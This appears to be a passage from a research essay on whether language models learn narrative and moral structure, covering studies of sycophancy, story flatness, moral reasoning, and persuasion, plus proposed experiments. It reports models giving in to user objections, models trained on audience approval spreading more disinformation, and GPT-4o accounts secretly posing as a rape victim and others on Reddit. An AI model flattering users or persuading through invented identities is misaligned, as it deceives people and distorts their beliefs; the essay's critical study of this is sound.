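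Yang and colleagues emphasise that the instruction-tuned models reached at least 85 per cent of the final model's score in every comparison. This overstates the role of instruction tuning because it includes the base model's score. On the benchmark about opinions, OLMo 3 rose from 71.6 per cent as a base model to 79.6 after instruction tuning and 93.5 at the end. Instruction tuning produced only 37 per cent of the total increase. The biggest rise came in a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, when nobody was rating warmth.

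The results also depend on what counts as sycophancy. Yao and colleagues found that the base models they could test mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later version gave in more often than its base model. In the Tülu 3 family, models gave in most often after instruction tuning, and preference training reduced this. In OLMo 2, models gave in more often after each stage.

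These results don't rule out human approval as a cause. Other language models wrote a sizable part of the instruction data, and those models had already been through preference training. A new model can therefore learn a warm manner from examples that raters indirectly shaped. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this influence. Recent pretraining text also contains chatbot conversations, so a base model can learn the same manner before instruction training.

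Counting flattering examples may miss part of what preference training does. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a model could become more sycophantic after training on preference data with no obvious sycophancy. Agreement of any kind appeared in 5.93 per cent of the preferred answers and 6.41 per cent of the rejected ones. The researchers suspect the effect comes from a faint signal spread across many ordinary examples.

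Studies of sycophancy concern what pleases the person in the conversation. A model that tells Dana she was right to shout has validated her, but it hasn't shown that it could make a stranger care about her. These studies can explain why assistants sound warm, but very little about why stories appeal to people.

### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to appeal to an audience and recorded what changed. They used Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, both already tuned as assistants. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In a second method, they also trained it to predict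 what the simulated audience thought of both messages.

The trained models became somewhat more appealing. In the best case, the posts Qwen wrote after training won 57.5 per cent of comparisons with those it wrote before. In the one setting El and Zou tested with people, participants also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent.

Other changes came with this, according to GPT-4o, which checked the messages:

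| Behaviour | Before | Trained on winners | Also trained on thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, disinformation in posts | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Llama, populist campaign rhetoric | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Llama, misleading sales pitches | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, comes from the first row, where disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. For Llama, disinformation in posts fell. The abstract also combines results from different models. For elections, it reports Llama's gain in votes alongside Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

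The campaign statements are the most relevant to moral framing. In El and Zou's example, the model's statement described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution before training, and as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" afterwards. The new version adds an attacker, so it has both someone who harms and something that is harmed. This structure matches the template that Gray and Schein think underlies all moral judgement. The wording also became more heated, so we can't tell from this example which change the audience liked. The models already wrote this way in about a quarter of their statements before the training, and the training made the pattern a little more common.

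Disinformation needs a different explanation. El and Zou kept one message out of every two, so selection could at most have doubled the share of false messages, to about 3.3 per cent for Qwen's posts. The trained models exceeded this, so Qwen did more than copy the proportion of falsehoods in its examples. In one case, the original post about a bombing gave no casualty figures, one trained model correctly reported at least 78 deaths, and the other wrote 80. Perhaps Qwen learned that vivid details win and then got some of them wrong. The extra training could also have made it less accurate in general. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help to distinguish these explanations.

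### Why models sound morally mature

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, examined another effect that people often attribute to training on approval. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife, and had other models classify the answers by Kohlberg's stages. In his theory, moral reasoning starts with avoiding punishment, moves on to social expectations and rules, and may eventually reach abstract principles.

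| Stages | Models' answers | Typical human answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: punishment, self-interest, others' expectations | 4% | about 30% |
| 4: rules and social order | 10% | about 50% |
| 5–6: abstract principles | 86% | about 20% |

The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 to 5.61, and asking models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Some models also defended their choices with higher principles than the choices seemed to reflect. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that alignment training teaches models how mature moral reasoning sounds without teaching them to reason that way.

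The uniform tone is well documented, but its cause is unclear. All 13 models that Kasat and colleagues studied had been through later training, so the study has no base model to compare them with. Among these models, the type of later training had no significant effect on the Kohlberg stage (p = 0.065). The researchers acknowledge that they found a correlation and did not demonstrate a cause. They also note that Kohlberg's top stages resemble what alignment training aims for, which makes high scores partly a matter of definition.

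As a partial control, they cite Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that should have had less training on moral questions. They say it used sparser moral vocabulary and scored lower than its general-purpose counterparts. But its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, which was the general-purpose model closest to it in size and the lowest scorer of all 13 models.

Pretraining could produce the same tone. Much of the writing about these dilemmas comes from philosophers, textbooks and students' essays, which normally appeal to rights and principles. The human figures come from asking people how they reason, and most of those people never publish anything on the subject. A base model would probably sound just as principled if it continued the stolen-drug dilemma as a philosophy essay, but it might sound quite different if it continued it as a forum thread.

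## What models do in their own stories and arguments

A model may recognise a narrative pattern without using it in its own writing. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the plots GPT-4 invented in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* They took 819 Wikipedia synopses of lesser-known films, changed the names, and gave GPT-4 each film's genre and opening situation. GPT-4 then wrote its own synopsis of about the same length. Annotators with a background in English or story analysis read 440 of the synopses and labelled how the main character's fortunes changed.

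| Arc | Films | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall ("riches to rags") | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall-rise-fall ("Oedipus") | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Steady rise ("rags to riches") | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The most common arc in the films was "man in a hole", a fall followed by a rise, which GPT-4 chose more than half the time. These arcs are better evidence about structure than arcs computed from cheerful and gloomy words, because people identified them by reading the plots.

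The annotators also marked five turning points. The first three, which set up the story and commit the hero to a goal, came at about the same places in both sets. GPT-4 placed the major setback and climax too early and often resolved them quickly.

The measurement of suspense is less convincing. GPT-4 supplied three adjectives for the main character's emotions at each sentence, and a dictionary gave each adjective an intensity score. The films scored higher, especially in the second half. But the score measures how agitated the character is, so it would miss most of the suspense in Brewer and Lichtenstein's story about the car bomb.

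GPT-4 used a familiar structure without being asked to, but in a narrow and cheerful form. Tian and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have pushed it towards positive stories. When they worked turning points into the process, suspense improved by about 40 per cent over a plain prompt.

Other researchers have found the same narrowness. Elkins describes an analysis by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 model-written stories about many countries. Nearly all had the same plot, in which someone from a small town settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition or putting on a local event. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) reports that five DeepSeek continuations of Chinese genre fiction all followed the same sequence of events, from amnesia to the outcome of a battle. Human writers who follow established plots tend to use a wider range of narrative steps.

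### Newer models and the end of the story

In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how early a story gives away its ending. After each sentence, one language model wrote 100 guesses at the ending, and a second model compared them with the actual ending. The score is the share of wrong guesses, so a high score means an unpredictable story.

In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", for example, a married man walks a woman home and she shows him her tiny flat. With 91 per cent of the story over, 45 of the 100 guesses were still wrong, including one in which he pulled her to him.

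The researchers compared stories from *The New Yorker* with amateur fiction and with stories that ten leading models wrote from a single prompt without revising. They also looked up or computed each group's score on EQ-Bench, a writing benchmark that uses Claude Sonnet 4 to grade stories on 22 criteria.

| Stories | Wrong guesses, whole story | Wrong guesses, last fifth | EQ-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
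| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 78.6 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur, from workshops) | 0.693 | 0.311 | 60.9 |
| StoryStar (amateur, self-published) | 0.656 | 0.375 | 45.8 |
| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.694 | 0.329 | 83.8 |

Sui and colleagues' conclusion that models "cannot hold tension" is too sweeping, because GPT-5.2 held it about as well as the amateur writers. But the gap between models and professional fiction is large, and it is largest near the end of the story, as it was for GPT-4. EQ-Bench shows no such gap, and none of its criteria is about tension.

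A story can be predictable and still be tense. Elkins points out that romance readers know from the start that the couple will get together, and keep reading to find out how. The guesses also came from a language model, Qwen3-32B, which may predict other models' stories easily because it tends to write in similar ways. Sui and colleagues didn't use Qwen to write any of the stories, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also had five expert readers rate the tension in six generated stories. The ratings correlated with the scores at 0.66, but with only six stories that could well be chance.

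The models did better with a plan. Sui and colleagues had them extract the main beats of a published story, adapt these to a new idea, and specify what to withhold from the reader at each point. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of wrong guesses in the last fifth rose from 0.137 to 0.340, closing a little under half of the gap with *The New Yorker*. So at least part of the gap comes from the models' default behavior rather than a limit on their ability.

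*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar default in a newer model. The researchers had GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-27B continue suspense stories and stand-up routines. In one routine, a comedian complains that schools now teach a longer way to reach the same answer. He spends the next passage on set-up, then compares the method to making a visitor at the front door walk round to the back. Qwen put a joke in both passages. It tended to add jokes nearly everywhere, which left little time for anticipation.

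Showing the models a similar human example hardly helped. Li, Kapadia and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict how funny or suspenseful the next passage of a human text would be, and told the writing model to aim for that level. This brought the rhythm 12 to 35 per cent closer to the human one. Some of that gain is built into the method, because GPT-5.4-mini picked the closest to the target of six drafts of each passage and also scored the finished text.

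### Where the flatness comes from

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of training that makes stories flat. They cut human stories off partway through and had OLMo 32B continue them, first as a base model and then after each later stage of training. Among other things, they measured how unevenly the topic moves from sentence to sentence. A human story may dwell on one thing for a while and then jump. Compared with the original endings of *New Yorker* stories, the base model's continuations were 8 per cent less uneven, the instruction-tuned model's 15 per cent and the final model's 22 per cent.

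Sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity also became rarer during training, and neutral ones became more common. The final model wrote in nearly the same style whichever kind of story it was continuing. Differences in style between the study's three kinds of story were more than 90 per cent smaller than in the human originals.

The comparison between the base model and the instruction-tuned one is somewhat imperfect, because the base model continued the text while the later versions received a chat instruction. An uneven rhythm also isn't necessarily a good one. Still, the model that had learned least from ratings was closest to human fiction, which is hard to explain if narrative variety comes from raters' approval. The result fits better with the idea that pretraining supplies the variety and later training narrows it. Li, Zhu and colleagues also cite a finding by Hamilton and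 Mimno that the names, settings and professions that recur in model stories come from preference data, not pretraining text.

Most of these measures concern changes from one sentence to the next. A writer can vary those skilfully without knowing where the story is going, so the base model's results don't show that it had mastered plot.

### What readers prefer

Readers may not notice or mind when a story is flat. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a blind comparison in which writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three chatbots imitated 50 celebrated authors. All worked from the same detailed instructions about content and wrote excerpts of up to 450 words. Before a second round, the researchers further trained a separate copy of ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 of these authors. The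 judges were 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers.

The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they are. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability $p$, the odds of choosing it are $p/(1-p)$ and the odds of choosing the human one are $(1-p)/p$. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

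After the extra training, the trained readers' odds ratio for style was 8.16, which therefore means that they chose the AI excerpt 74 per cent of the time. The table gives all the results in this form. The paper states the percentages in the last column, and those in the column before it follow from the formula.

| Readers | Question | AI chosen, ordinary chatbots | AI chosen, after training on the author |
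|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in writing | better writing | 27% | 58% |
| Trained in writing | closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General | better writing | 57% | 70% |
| General | closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

General readers slightly preferred the chatbots' writing even without the extra training, although they rarely agreed about which excerpt was better. Trained readers preferred the human writing until the model was given extra training on the author's work. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which seems to be a companion to this experiment and not an independent replication, reports a similar reversal. By majority vote, experts favoured the human writing in 82.7 per cent of comparisons before the model's extra training and in about 38 per cent after it.

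The extra training changed mostly the prose. The instructions had already settled much of the content, and 450 words leave little room for a plot. Software that detects AI writing flagged 97 per cent of the ordinary chatbots' excerpts but only 3 per cent of those written after the extra training. Before that training, expert readers were less likely to choose excerpts that the software rated as more likely to be AI-written, and clichés accounted for part of this. So a change mostly in surface features was enough to reverse expert opinion.

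The amount an author had written made almost no difference to how well the model did. If the model had been learning the craft from scratch, more text should have helped. Perhaps it could already write like this, and the extra training removed the habits of an assistant.

Models can now write a page of prose as well as trained writers, and in some conditions better. No equally good study has tested readers on whole stories by recent models, but measurements of plot suggest that models are still behind human writers at that length. Readers can also judge an excerpt better written without being moved by it.

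Models do well at a more everyday kind of emotional writing. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read relationship advice by humans and by AI, sometimes with a false label saying who wrote it. They rated the AI's advice higher for quality, for understanding the other person's feelings, and for apparent willingness to help. The label didn't affect this preference. Someone like Dana might get a reply that strangers consider more understanding than a human one. As with other warm replies from finished assistants, this quality could come from pretraining or from the ratings used in later training.

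### Moral language in rewriting

Many people use models to polish their writing, and a small edit can change who seems to be at fault. For example, changing "Mark did not mention Dana" to "Mark failed to credit Dana" adds blame by implying that Mark owed Dana credit.

Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, studied how language models change the moral content of tweets, Reddit posts and news. Twelve open models revised, rewrote or continued each text. Four were versions that developers had altered to stop them refusing requests. Some prompts didn't mention morality, some told the model to emphasise any moral dimension it found, and some told it to strengthen or weaken a particular moral foundation. A classifier called ME2-BERT scored each text from 0 to 1 on each of the five original moral foundations,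 before and after the model's changes.

The researchers found that the amount of moral change depended on both the editing task and the prompt. They had expected heavier editing to cause larger changes. The prompts that didn't mention morality matter most here, because they didn't request any of the moral changes that resulted.

But the way the researchers chose their texts probably exaggerates the change. Of 80,700 texts that people had given a moral label, they kept the 10,490 for which the classifier's answer matched the human labels exactly, and added an equal number of non-moral texts. Suppose the classifier scores a tweet about betrayal at 0.52 for loyalty, just above the cut-off of 0.5. The tweet is included, but at 0.48 it would have been left out. A harmless rewording might easily move the score below the cut-off. Only the original texts had to pass this test, so some apparent moral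 change would occur even if every rewrite were faithful. Running the classifier on careful human paraphrases of the same texts would show how much change to expect from faithful rewrites.

The classifier matched people exactly on only 13 per cent of the moral texts, which is another reason for caution. It may be wrong about the new version of a text even when the researchers chose the original because the classifier was right about it.

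Models have not relied especially on emotion in their arguments. Stanford HAI describes a GPT-3-era experiment in which readers found AI-written political messages more factual and logical than human ones, less angry, and less dependent on storytelling. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the most thorough recent study of persuasion also suggests that they persuade with facts.

### Why models win arguments

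*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 15 minutes with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

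| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had a good opportunity to do well. They chose the issues, were paid to do research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

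The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and had it write messages about as long as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0.

This is the best evidence against moral or narrative craft as the main cause of the AI's lead. If the AI were better at telling stories or judging what people care about, it should still have had an edge over opponents who wrote at the same length and speed, but it had none.

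The number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by 6 or 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion. Counting only accurate claims reduced this to 75 per cent, and people mostly could not tell when a claim was false.

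The AI's ability to write more and faster explains its lead over the coached debaters better than it explains its whole effect. Without limits on length and speed, the AI moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with 9.7 for the debaters. With the limits, it was still about as persuasive as they were, so it kept roughly 70 per cent of its effect. Craft could account for some of that 70 per cent, and it would only have to be about as good as a champion debater's to do so.

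The number of claims is a good predictor of persuasion across all the groups, but one comparison suggests that it isn't the only thing that matters. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies an increase from about three to between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 but only tied with the debaters. Either the debaters chose much better claims or they were doing something else that worked.

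Hackenburg and colleagues looked for an effect of story and values among the human persuaders. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, on their partner's values, or on open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, and may have turned to stories when they had run out of facts or when the other person was stubborn. The researchers told the AI to rely on information, because earlier work had found that strategy the most effective, so the experiment doesn't show what the AI would have done without that instruction.

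Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes some of that earlier work, a UK AI Security Institute study with more than 42,000 participants. Prompting models to include many facts made them more persuasive, while tailoring the message to a person's attitudes and background had little effect. If models persuaded mainly by finding the right moral appeal for each person, tailoring should have mattered more.

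One experiment, reported in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), did vary the use of story directly. People read AI-composed stories about a civic issue that consisted mainly of either lived experiences or opinions. The experiences produced more respect and trust towards people with other views, but they didn't directly change anyone's position. This could explain both sets of results, since a story may change how readers feel about a person without changing their view of a policy, and most persuasion trials measure only views of policy. None of these trials varied story, moral appeal and information separately while keeping the length the same.

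People's behaviour may affect persuasion as much as the model's text does. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which all participants discussed a question with a language model, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. The model was the same in both conditions, so neither craft nor information can explain the difference.

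This also complicates the test with the slower AI. Participants found the restricted AI more humanlike, so they may have argued with it more. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the unrestricted AI's long, fast messages may also have left people too little time to think of objections. Either effect would make quantity look more important than the information itself.

### Donations

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. They talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

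Claude was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, which is again an information-based strategy. But the reason for its success is less clear than in the policy debates. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't repeat the test with shorter, slower messages. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about, including stirring their emotions. The largest difference was in helping them plan how to act. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been persuaded, but they make emotional skill a more plausible explanation here than in the policy debates. Earlier research also found that conversations full of information were *less* effective at getting people to take political action.

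Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that people were giving away fractions of a pound, which may not be a good guide to real donations. This is a fair criticism of the size of the effect, but it applies equally to the canvassers, so it doesn't explain why they did worse.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that politics does not yet show the results we would expect if models persuaded better than professionals. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. When one campaign used a chatbot to text voters, 1.7 per cent of them replied. Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on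 foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, which described five operations, none of which had gained a real audience.

Not all of this bears on the laboratory results. Most of the campaign money went on advertisements, while the experiments tested conversations. So many things affect an election result that a modest effect of AI could easily go unnoticed. The first OpenAI report is about much older models.

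The chatbot campaign is the closest match, and its failure is compatible with everything Hackenburg and colleagues found. Suppose that every voter who replied moved by 14 points, as people did in the experiments. Averaged over all the voters who received a message, the change would be

$$0.017 \times 14 \approx 0.24$$

points on a 100-point scale. Only 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, so the real figure was probably lower.

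The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

Tadepalli and Simon give much the same explanation, which is that participants in an experiment, unlike voters, have agreed to pay attention. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. This saving is useful for a campaign, but much smaller than the fivefold or tenfold advantage that the low cost of generating text might suggest.

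A well-told story can hold the attention of someone who has no other reason to keep reading, while a long list of facts works best on someone who has already agreed to listen. The laboratory studies may therefore underrate narrative skill, because their participants were already paying attention. The chatbots' difficulty in keeping voters' attention is a sign that they lack narrative skill, but a weak one, because most people ignore political messages from humans too.

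Models have persuaded people outside the laboratory when those people wanted to listen. Linch describes an experiment that researchers in Zurich ran secretly on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose members invite others to change their minds. Accounts run with GPT-4o were more persuasive than about 98 per cent of the forum's users. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments on a similar task, the model reached only about the 78th percentile.

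Some of the Zurich accounts backed their arguments with invented life stories. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. An invented first-person story of harm is a narrative device as well as a lie, and it may be part of why the accounts did so well. The 98 per cent figure can't separate the effect of the invented lives from that of the arguments.

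## How to test for learned structure

To separate structure from wording, an experiment has to change each independently. It could start with a newly written story much like the quarrel over the sales report. One writer swaps the two names, which reverses who took credit for whose work but leaves nearly every word in place. Another writer retells the original in the stiff prose of a personnel file, keeping the events, their order and the point of view. A fourth version combines both changes.

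Each reader sees one version and rates their sympathy for Dana from 1 to 9. The language model reads every version and forecasts its average rating. A word-count baseline also forecasts these averages. It is a simple statistical model that researchers fit to people's ratings of other stories, using only how often each word occurs.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Version | People | Model's forecast | Word-count baseline |
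|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Names swapped | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Flat prose | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Flat prose, names swapped | 4.4 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

Swapping the names in the original lowers people's ratings by 2.0 points, the model's forecast by 1.6 and the baseline by 0.1. The model therefore captures 80 per cent of the structural effect (1.6/2.0), and the baseline captures 5 per cent (0.1/2.0).

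The baseline is mainly a check on the edit. A name swap changes a few pronouns, so the baseline should hardly move. If it fell by a point, the writer would have changed the vocabulary by accident, and that change could account for some of the model's 1.6 points.

The two flat versions are the harder test, because a model that gets the structure right only when the wording reveals it could do well on the original pair and fail on the flat one. In the invented data, people's sympathy falls by 1.9 points between the flat versions, and the model's forecast falls by 1.5 points, still 79 per cent of the human drop.

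A model that imitated only surface features might instead forecast 5.4 for the flat story and 5.3 for the flat story with the names swapped. It would then capture only 5 per cent of the structural effect, no more than the baseline. Its forecast would also have dropped by 1.2 points when the prose became flat, although people's ratings dropped by only 0.5. Schröder and colleagues found a fairly similar pattern when they made small edits. On average, GPT-4o-mini's ratings moved only 19 per cent as far as people's, and CENTAUR's 57 per cent. These percentages overstate how well the models tracked people's ratings, because they also count movements in the wrong direction.

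An average can hide a model's failure to separate edits that matter from edits that don't. Suppose people's sympathy falls by 4.0 points in one story and doesn't change in another. A model that predicts a fall of 1.6 points in both still scores 80 per cent, because the average human fall is 2.0. Researchers should therefore compare the changes story by story. They should also include edits that ought to make no difference, such as swapping the names of two people who only witness the quarrel.

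The experiment doesn't need an enormous number of readers. If ratings of the same text have a standard deviation of 2 points and 20 people read each version, the difference between two versions of one story has a standard error of

$$2\sqrt{2/20} \approx 0.63.$$

This falls to 0.10 when averaged over 40 stories, before counting real differences between the stories. That takes 3,200 ratings from 800 people who each read four different stories.

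### How far existing experiments got

Researchers have already used a crossed design to study suspense in human readers. In *Confronting a Paradox*, Delatorre, León and colleagues (2018) varied a story's style, its ending and whether readers knew the ending in advance, which makes eight possible versions. Knowing the ending significantly reduced suspense, according to Matlin and colleagues, who did not test their own altered versions on human readers. An easy next step would be to compare how much people's and models' ratings change across the eight versions. However, the story has been public since 2018, so a model might do well partly from memory.

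In *Creating Suspenseful Stories*, Xie and Riedl (2024) tested how structural changes affect suspense by asking ninety people to compare pairs of generated stories, with and without clues that the hero was going to fail. The story with clues was more suspenseful in 57.9 per cent of their answers and less suspenseful in 10.9 per cent. But clues add threatening words as well as threatening events. A better-controlled comparison varied only whether the story explained the failure before or after it happened. Explaining it beforehand had only a slight advantage.

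A model's forecast may also understate what the model has learned. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) used pairs of stories that were identical except that one contained an inconsistency like the one in the paper's title. At the inconsistency, the models' activations and the probabilities they gave to the words differed between the two stories. But when the models rated each story's coherence at the end, their ratings didn't reliably distinguish the two. A poor forecast in the crossed experiment would therefore be a reason to look inside the model before concluding that it had learned nothing.

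### Safeguards

The stories must be new to the model. Matlin and colleagues note that James Bond stories are in the pretraining data of every model they tested. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Reddit posts from January to March 2025 to reduce the overlap with training text. Recent posts only help with models trained on older data, and some may have been written by chatbots. It would be safer to pay people to write stories and keep them unpublished until the experiment is over.

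People should write the altered versions too. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit of Gemini's rewrites, 94 per cent passed every check. The other 6 per cent hardly matter if an edit flips a quarter of all verdicts, but they do matter if it flips only 7 per cent. Readers should also answer a few factual questions, so that researchers can drop any pair where the new wording changed what people thought had happened.

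Researchers can also check edits meant to change suspense by counting wrong guesses at the ending, as Sui and colleagues did. Model judges would be a poor substitute because they tend to reward urgent language and explicit emotional labels. Researchers should look at how the share of correct guesses changes over the story, not only at its average. In Joy Williams's "The Fellow", the share repeatedly rises and falls as each new twist overturns the last, but its average of 60 per cent suggests little tension.

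The noise floor should be calculated with the same formula as the effect. If repeated forecasts for one unaltered text have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two single forecasts has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so one pair of forecasts can't reveal an effect of 0.1. With ten forecasts for each version of 40 stories, the standard error of the average difference falls below 0.04.

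Researchers should also average results over several question formats, since Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's structured formats produced matching verdicts only 67.6 per cent of the time. Useful formats would include a numerical forecast, a choice between two versions, and a free description of readers' likely reactions, which people then score.

Finally, readers should come from more than one culture. Matlin and colleagues compared German readers' ratings of *The Sandman* with models' ratings of an English translation, and they acknowledge that translation may lose nuances. Ideally, writers in each country would contribute stories in their own language. If readers in one country forgive Dana for shouting in front of the office and readers in another don't, the model should forecast that disagreement, because a single forecast for all readers could be accurate in the first country and wrong in the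 second.

### Control tasks for probes

Researchers could look inside the model with a probe for which character wronged the other. But a probe can be accurate because it learned the task itself, and not because the activations make the answer easy to read. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. Their probes labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The quantity of interest is

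$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network scores slightly higher on the real task, but it can learn almost any labels, so its 97.3 per cent is weak evidence about ELMo.

The control needs a pattern that a probe could exploit for the wrong reason, because no probe could predict the labels of new stories if each story had its own random label. For example, all office quarrels could get one random label and all hospital quarrels another. A probe that does well on this control can recognise settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls of this kind. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's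 written reasoning help to solve a task when researchers patch them in. Early states help more often than late ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore also trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

High selectivity isn't enough to show that activations encode moral framing, because a probe that only detected words like "cruel" would also fail on random labels and so be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far for moral framing when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. A high score on a control task can also mislead, since it doesn't always reflect the probe's own capacity to learn. Random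 labels attached to words are easy to learn from any activations that record which word is present. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74 per cent on a control task, although another test suggested that it could learn very little by itself.

Paraphrasing is a more direct test. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on scenarios from five ethical frameworks, and accuracy reached 95 per cent for virtue ethics. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the old ones, because the probes had partly learned the benchmark's templates. Steering a model along the probes' directions changed whether it preferred option A or B but didn't make its answers more accurate.

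The crossed stories would make this test easy. Researchers could train the probe on the vivid versions and test it on the flat ones, with different stories in each set.

### Steering a story and asking its readers

A probe that passes these tests still might not read anything the model uses. To find out, researchers can remove the probe's direction while the model writes. If $v$ has length one, subtracting the activation's score along it gives

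$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

In the toy model with three numbers, the activation (3, 4, 9) scored 5.0 along the care direction, and removal turns it into (0, 0, 9). But zero isn't neutral there, since even the etiquette texts scored above 2. It is better to set the score to its average over all texts, $m$:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h - m)\,v.$$

With $m = 4.7$, the result is (2.82, 3.76, 9), which is much closer to what the model normally produces.

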